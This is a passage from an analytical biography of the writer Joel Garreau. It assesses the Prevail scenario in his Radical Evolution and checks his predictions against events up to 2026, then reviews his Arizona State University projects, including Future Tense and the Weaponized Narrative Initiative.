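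Rubin answered that every one of Garreau's scenarios, including Prevail, fundamentally alters human life, and that a person can value ordinary life without a grand plan for the future. Rubin's argument is stronger, because few critics wanted to block imagination entirely, and a society can refuse one technology while developing others. Garreau's own Prevail scenario depends on people being able to make such choices. Garreau was more convincing when he doubted that anyone could stop the GRIN technologies worldwide, since a ban would have to hold in every country able to develop them.

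Cascio (2006), in *Remaking Ourselves*, thought Garreau had underplayed this international competition. (Cascio disclosed that Garreau had consulted him early in the writing.) The DARPA chapter supports the criticism. President Eisenhower created the agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that no rival's technology would surprise the United States again. Governments that think this way will find it hard to give up a technology that a rival might keep.

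### The argument for Prevail

Garreau bases his Prevail scenario partly on history, because people have often muddled through when events seemed certain to defeat them. But history is a biased sample, because an event that ended humanity would have left nobody to record it. Many smaller societies did not muddle through. In Exodus, one of Garreau's own examples, the Israelites take forty years to cross a desert that he says a tank can cross in a day, and his Hell scenario would arrive in less time than their crossing took.

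He also argues that ordinary people rise to the occasion because it is the right thing to do, as the British did against Nazi Germany. But Britain also had the English Channel and, in time, two very powerful allies. The Poles were brave too, and Germany overran Poland in about five weeks. The war was also an obvious emergency, whereas enhancement may arrive as a series of convenient products, with no clear moment to resist.

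Lanier also argues that computers' effects on people do not grow exponentially, even though the computers themselves may improve that fast. Chips have become far cheaper without making people wiser, and faster machines have not brought equal improvements in software. This is the best part of his argument, because people, laws and habits do shape the effects of most inventions. It works less well against Joy's fears, because an engineered germ could spread without society adopting it.

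Prevail also rests on the claim that cooperation can keep up with the challenges people face. Garreau wrote on his website that if challenges grow exponentially while human responses stay more or less flat, "we're obviously toast". Prevail therefore depends on whether there is a second curve, of people solving problems together from the bottom up, and whether anyone can bend it upwards. He later pursued this through the Prevail Project at Arizona State University.

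Lanier told Garreau that connection between people was growing gradually and that he was "not saying it's accelerating", so his ramp is not that second curve. A gradual ramp is enough for Lanier because he denies that technology's effects are exponential. If the challenges grow exponentially, as Garreau supposes, a steady ramp falls further behind every year. So Lanier needs to show that the effects of technology grow slowly, and Garreau needs to show that cooperation is speeding up.

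Showing that would require a way to measure cooperation. Garreau's choice, quoted by Cascio, is the intensity of links between humans rather than between transistors. Garreau has suggested eBay, Facebook, Twitter and the spread of mobile phones in poor countries as possible early signs. But those networks also link swindlers to their victims, so the number of connections doesn't measure cooperation. A better test would compare how long a new technology takes to spread with how long people take to agree on a response to the harm it does. If the second time were shrinking at least as fast as the first across many technologies, that would show Garreau's curve. Lanier would probably distrust even this test, since he doubts that anything people can measure is very complex.

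Garreau told a story about slow adaptation in a 2009 talk, recorded in Lippard's notes, *Joel Garreau on the future of cities*. Early Spanish maps showed California as an island. Explorers who carried their boats inland and found no sea reported the mistake, but officials told them they must have been somewhere else. Correcting the maps took a century and a royal decree.

The most basic objection is that Prevail is more a hope than a scenario. Garreau writes that there are unlimited versions of it, and elsewhere he has described it as a faith in human stubbornness, based on a hunch. Almost any future in which people survive and remain recognisably human would fit, and his nine-nations map had the same problem. Prevail is still useful as an argument against fatalism, because people who think the outcome is fixed have no reason to try to change it. But readers naturally prefer it to the other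 two, much as Kleiner's clients preferred anything to Gruel. Thompson also noted in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, a 2007 essay in the journal Zygon, that Prevail "wins favor" in the book.

### What has happened since

*Radical Evolution* opens by contrasting the "Enhanced" with the "Naturals", who choose not to be enhanced. In a version of this story that Garreau told in about 2009, a girl then in second grade comes home from law school fifteen years later. Her enhanced classmates have total recall and can stop a wound bleeding by concentrating on it, stay awake for a week and exchange silent messages that seem almost telepathic. He said the story was a credible portrayal of the near future, not a prediction.

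That girl would now be about 24, the right age for law school, and she has no such classmates. No drug or implant on sale in 2026 gives a healthy person any of those powers. The medical side of the story has held up better, since brain implants descended from work like Belle's have let some paralysed people control computers and robotic arms by thought. Garreau overestimated how quickly a treatment for a few patients would become a product for everyone else. A large part of the reason is that the implants require brain surgery, from which a healthy student has much less to gain than a paralysed patient does.

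The book also reported that Olympic officials feared gene doping, the use of gene transfer to improve performance, would reach athletes well before the 2008 Beijing Games. No case was confirmed at those Games, but officials had no routine test for it, so this is only modest evidence that nobody tried.

In the 2009 talk, Garreau suggested that within ten years anything a laboratory could buy for $1 million would cost $1,000 at home. For that to happen, the price would have to halve ten times. Garreau also said that processors had doubled 32 times since 1959, or about once every 19 months. If prices halved at that rate, ten halvings would take almost 16 years, and the $1 million machine would still cost about $12,000 after ten years. Even gene sequencing, whose cost fell unusually fast, became only about a hundred times cheaper over that decade. Garreau ended the talk by saying that predictions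 usually fail because things turn out to be more complex and expensive than people think.

The book's boldest date is in the Singularity Scenario, in which greater-than-human intelligence appears before 2030, now three years away. Progress in AI has made that date much easier to take seriously than it was in 2005, but human enhancement has advanced far more slowly. The GRIN technologies have not advanced together, although the book's single Curve suggested they would.

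### Garreau on artificial intelligence

The Prevail chapter recounts an early argument about AI between Lanier and Garreau. Lanier said that computers were making people stupider. Garreau objected that an airline's telephone system could now understand callers and respond sensibly. Lanier replied that the caller was doing most of the adapting, by learning which few words the machine could handle. He thought that people who treat a computer as intelligent lower their behaviour to its level. That was a fair description of telephone systems in 2005, but it fits today's chatbots less well because people can talk to them in ordinary language. Lanier's related worry about letting machines do our thinking applies more strongly to chatbots.

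Garreau returned to the subject in a short note on his website before IBM's Watson computer played the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. He asked whether AI would replace information workers as cash machines had displaced bank tellers, or whether "intelligence augmentation" would make people exponentially smarter. His answer was "Probably both". The bank example is less gloomy than he implied, since the number of American tellers did not fall substantially for decades after cash machines arrived.

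In other notes he wrote that machines were approaching a kind of intelligence not much like the human mind, and recommended a Wired article on trading algorithms that had made the stock market too complex for people to understand or control. In the Watson note he hoped the technologist John Seely Brown was right that being human is essentially about "asking questions, not answering them".

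## Arizona State University and Garreau's present roles

In January 2010 Garreau became Lincoln Professor of Law, Culture and Values at Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law. The job grew out of the Prevail scenario. He also joined the affiliated faculty of the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, a university centre that studies how research affects society, and took charge of the Prevail Project, a new enterprise at the law school.

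Garreau, a journalist, was an unusual appointment for a law school, and the reasons his new colleagues gave had little to do with law. In the university's announcement, ASU News' *Influential author joins ASU to direct new law project*, the dean, Paul Schiff Berman, said Garreau would link the school's work on science and law to policy audiences at home and abroad. Peter French, who directed the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, thought Garreau could explain the center's research on military technology and human enhancement to the public in a way that others might find difficult. Daniel Sarewitz, a co-director of the consortium, valued Garreau's contacts in Washington, where the consortium had its other office. The other co-director, David Guston, had already worked with Garreau for a couple of years on ways to anticipate the effects of nanotechnology.

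Arizona State University seems to have hired Garreau mainly to find an audience for its research. Nobody in the announcement mentioned teaching or legal scholarship. Garreau said he came because the university put "arm wavers, like me" together with "the makers", some of whom were creating new forms of life. He said Harvard and Berkeley did not bring the two groups together.

### The Prevail Project

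The project's full name was The Prevail Project: Wise Governance for Challenging Futures, and Berman called it a think tank. It aimed to collect early signs that people were learning to direct technological change from the bottom up.

Much of the technology in question was military. Garreau planned to work with a consortium, managed by French's centre, that studied new weapons and enhanced or robotic soldiers. He asked people to imagine that someone had raised such questions in 1944, before the first nuclear bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr did raise them that year, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to plan for international control of the bomb, but neither took his advice.

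There is little record of what the project produced. ASU News' *Garreau on military technology forum* describes a student forum on 29 April 2010 in which Garreau took part as the project's director. He also gave a keynote speech at a Ford conference, according to ASU News' *Law professor gives keynote, video interview at Ford conference*. His consultancy, the Garreau Group, lists Ford as a client, so it is unclear whether he spoke for the university or for the business. There is no good evidence that the project ever published a list of signs, or a way to tell a real sign from a passing fashion.

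In March 2017, Stratfor's biography of Garreau still listed the project among his "current passions". Arizona State University now lists him as the project's founding director, but that title doesn't show whether anyone runs it today.

### Future Tense and Emerge

Future Tense, which began in 2010, was a partnership between the university, the Washington think tank New America and the online magazine Slate. Its purpose was to get policymakers and the public talking about how to govern new technologies.

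Accounts of how Future Tense started differ a little. *Future Tense 'leaps gap' between technology, society* (2014), in the student newspaper The State Press, credits Garreau with connecting the university to New America and says Slate joined later. According to ASU News' *Future Tense* (2020), Garreau, who was also a fellow at New America, noticed that the two institutions thought alike about technology and approached Andrés Martinez, who led the fellowship programme, but New America was already talking to Slate. The University of Minnesota's grant record *Future Tense* shows that the Nathan Cummings Foundation gave $250,000 for a year starting on 18 February 2010, with Gary Marchant of Arizona State as principal investigator. Foundations seldom award that much within a few weeks, so the planning probably began before Garreau's appointment took effect.

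Garreau was therefore more a matchmaker than the sole founder, and other people did much of the daily work. Martinez became editorial director, and Torie Bosch edited the Future Tense channel at Slate. In its first year, the channel carried 43 pieces by 13 of the university's staff and students and averaged 2 million viewers a month over four months, according to ASU News' *Future Tense*. By January 2020, 120 people from the university had contributed.

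The partnership also held events in Washington and New York for what The State Press called "heavy hitters" from Congress, the White House, the military and the press. Garreau said the aim was to tell them what was coming slightly before they needed to know. The events were more like talk shows than academic conferences, and Garreau said the organizers "put a premium on keeping people awake."

In 2016 the university's Center for Science and the Imagination added a series of short stories, Future Tense Fiction. An anthology of 14 stories came out in 2019. ASU News' *ASU-Slate publication catches attention of Hollywood movie makers* (2023) reported that Ben Stiller was to direct a film of another story, about love and memory inside a computer simulation. The fiction is now the most visible part of the project, but there is no good evidence that Garreau was much involved in it.

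Future Tense continues without Slate, which was still a partner in May 2023. Future Tense's website describes it as a project of Arizona State University, while the Center for Science and the Imagination's staff profile *Joey Eschrich* describes it as a partnership with New America. The stories now come out monthly, with the magazine Issues in Science and Technology as a partner.

Garreau also founded and co-directed Emerge, an annual festival where artists and scientists performed and showed their work. The archive beneath the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Future Tense Fiction Book Launch* includes accounts of it. One year the festival was held in a circus tent in a downtown Phoenix car park, where two "shifty evangelists" invited visitors to a Digital Tabernacle to confess their digital sins. Another performer made music with drones and noted that they might fall on someone's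 head. It is unclear whether the university still holds the festival.

### Seven Horizons, the Guide Project and Polyplexus

Arizona State University's profile of Garreau lists him as founding director of the Seven Horizons Project, but there is no good source for what the project did, when it ran or who else took part.

Garreau was a founding co-director of the Guide Project, which is based in the university's Design School. Its premise is that some organisations already treat the future as something to design, but nobody has gathered what they have learned. It set out to find these organisations, work out which of their methods succeed, and write those methods up as a "pattern language". The architect Christopher Alexander made that term famous in the 1970s for a catalogue of solutions that builders could combine and reuse. The project's first product was to be a guidebook called *How to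 Design the Future*. Its website has pages of patterns and reading, but it is unclear whether anyone finished the guidebook.

Successful organisations are a poor guide by themselves, because a catalogue of them can't show whether failed organisations used the same methods. If they did, the methods don't explain the success.

Polyplexus was an online platform belonging to DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that Garreau had written about in *Radical Evolution*. DARPA's *Gamifying the Search for Strategic Surprise* describes how researchers used it to share evidence, connect it across fields and turn it into hypotheses and research proposals. DARPA (2019) announced its public launch in March that year. The programme manager, John Main, worked in the Defense Sciences Office, which Michael Goldblatt had run when Garreau profiled him. Arizona State University calls Garreau the "midwife" of its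 partnership with DARPA on the platform. The university doesn't explain what the partners did together, and no good source shows whether the partnership continues.

### Weaponized narrative

Garreau had worried about beliefs that resist evidence since his first year at the university. In *Environmentalism as Religion*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Garreau (2010) argued that environmentalism was taking the social form of a religion, with its own prophets, sins and heretics. He accepted that the evidence for global warming was overwhelming, but he doubted that people who had turned the cause into a faith could adapt when the facts changed.

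The essay quoted Braden Allenby, a professor of engineering and ethics at Arizona State. In 2017 the two men founded the Weaponized Narrative Initiative within the university's Center on the Future of War, working with New America. They had set out their argument in *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace* (2017), which Defense One published that January. By "weaponized narrative" they mean a story used to undermine an opponent's identity and will by creating confusion and division.

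Allenby and Garreau argued that people and institutions fall back on simple stories when they have more information than they can handle. A story that flatters a group also protects its members from inconvenient facts, because they come to trust only fellow believers. A hostile state can feed such stories to each group separately until the groups share very little, without provoking a military response. Allenby and Garreau thought Russia was already doing this and that the United States was badly behind. They also warned that such stories, if nobody countered them, made "soft authoritarianism" more likely, though not certain. Under that kind of rule, leaders play isolated communities against each other and seldom need open violence.

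One objection is that weaponized narrative is just propaganda under a new name. Allenby acknowledged to ASU News (2017) that the strategy was not new, but said the media had gained speed and reach. When an interviewer raised the point in ASU News' *The dangers of weaponized narratives* (2017), Garreau answered that dropping leaflets is to weaponized narrative "as hand grenades are to weapons of mass destruction". He supported this claim about the size of the effect by citing the growth in the volume, speed and variety of information. But more information also means more competition for attention, so an attacker's message can go unnoticed like any other.

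The Defense One article gives little evidence on this question. It names Brexit, the 2016 American election and the growth of the far right and far left as cases that combine local causes with "known or suspected" Russian efforts, but it does not estimate how much each contributed. Millions of people had their own reasons for voting as they did. Garreau complained that September that the social media companies were too secretive for anyone to know how the attacks had worked, and he was right about the secrecy, but it was also a reason to be less certain.

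One of the historical examples in Allenby and Garreau's article is wrong. They wrote that the medieval Church's picture of a universe with a fixed place for everyone "kept the peace" for centuries, because most people couldn't conceive of rebellion. But English rebels entered London in 1381 and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, and a huge peasant revolt spread across the German lands in 1524 and 1525. If the Church couldn't prevent these revolts when it had so few rivals, stories probably control people less well than they suppose.

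The article also tells Americans to defend themselves against weaponized narrative and "put it to our own uses", which is awkward because its main complaint is that such stories destroy rational debate. It calls faith in individual reason naive, which is hard to reconcile with the Prevail scenario's trust in ordinary people. By 2019 Garreau was describing the solution as "culture and values", which fits Prevail better but is much vaguer.

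Garreau hosted the initiative's podcast, according to the directory Chartable. ASU News' *Fighting the threats of the future now* (2019) describes a two-day workshop that the initiative held in May 2019 for about 50 people from universities, industry and the military. They used threatcasting, a method similar to scenario planning in which teams imagine a particular person facing a threat ten years ahead, then work out how to prevent it. The teams could draw on summaries of existing research, which gave them a better start than a two-day workshop usually allows. The university's Threatcasting Lab also published a report on the subject, *Information Disorder Machines*.

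Others have since taken over the work. According to the Future Security Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Ajit Maan, a philosopher who joined the university in 2019, directs a Weaponized Narrative Project that builds on the "prior effort" of Garreau and Allenby. (The report misspells her name as "Mann".) The initiative dates from 2023.

### A DARPA for human responses

Arizona State University says that all of Garreau's projects there share the idea that if DARPA can speed up the arrival of new technology, perhaps a similar effort can speed up the work of people trying to create a future in which humans thrive.

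DARPA has advantages that Garreau's ventures lacked. It spends billions of dollars a year, while the one documented grant for Future Tense was $250,000. Its customer, the American military, knows roughly what it wants. DARPA can also tell when a project has worked, for example by seeing whether a robotic arm moved when the monkey Belle thought about moving it. A humane response to technology has no single customer, and people disagree about what such a response would be, as Garreau and his critic Charles T. Rubin did over enhancement.

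Polyplexus fits the idea particularly badly. DARPA built it to get from a new concept to a research proposal faster. If it succeeded, it would speed up the technology and leave the people trying to respond even less time.

Audience figures can't show that the idea worked, because 2 million people can read about a technology without anyone governing it better. For the weaponized narrative work, a more useful measure would be how long it takes to warn the public after a campaign begins. Garreau complained in 2017 that Facebook had taken almost a year to reveal what it knew about Russian activity. If warnings came sooner across many campaigns, and the improvement was greatest where defenders used the initiative's methods, that would be real evidence. For Future Tense, someone could choose a set of technologies in advance and check whether officials wrote workable rules sooner for the ones its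 events had covered. The Guide Project could give its patterns to half of a group of similar organisations and compare the two halves' results.

No one appears to have run tests like these. The ventures may still have had influence, since a conversation at a Washington event could shape a law years later without leaving a trace, but there would also be no trace if they had achieved nothing.

### Garreau's roles in late 2026

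Several biographies of Garreau still in circulation are out of date. The New Atlantis presents him as the Lincoln Professor of Law, Culture and Values, but by September 2017 his title was professor of culture, values and emerging technologies. The Templeton-Cambridge fellowship's page, which dates from around the time of the 2010 essay, still lists him at The Washington Post. The Stratfor biography lists what he directed in 2017. In 2020, ASU News wrote that he had joined as a "research professor", which the original announcement contradicts.

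Garreau is now an emeritus professor, though there is no good source for when he became one. The university's account and his own website match on this and on his consultancy, but differ on some other points.

| Role | Arizona State University | Garreau's website |
|---|---|---|
| Professorship | Professor of Culture, Values and Emerging Technologies Emeritus, Office of the President | Same subject, in the Emeritus College |
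| The Garreau Group | Principal | Principal |
| New America | "Is or has served as" a fellow | Current Future Tense Fellow |
| Oxford | "Is or has served as" a fellow | Current affiliate of the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society |
| Cambridge, Berkeley and George Mason | "Is or has served as" a fellow | Past fellowships |

Only Joel Garreau's website supports the claim that he is still a fellow at New America and an affiliate at Oxford, because the university's wording covers both past and present fellowships. The Future Security Initiative's report also lists him as a faculty affiliate, but in the law school, where he started, rather than in the Office of the President.
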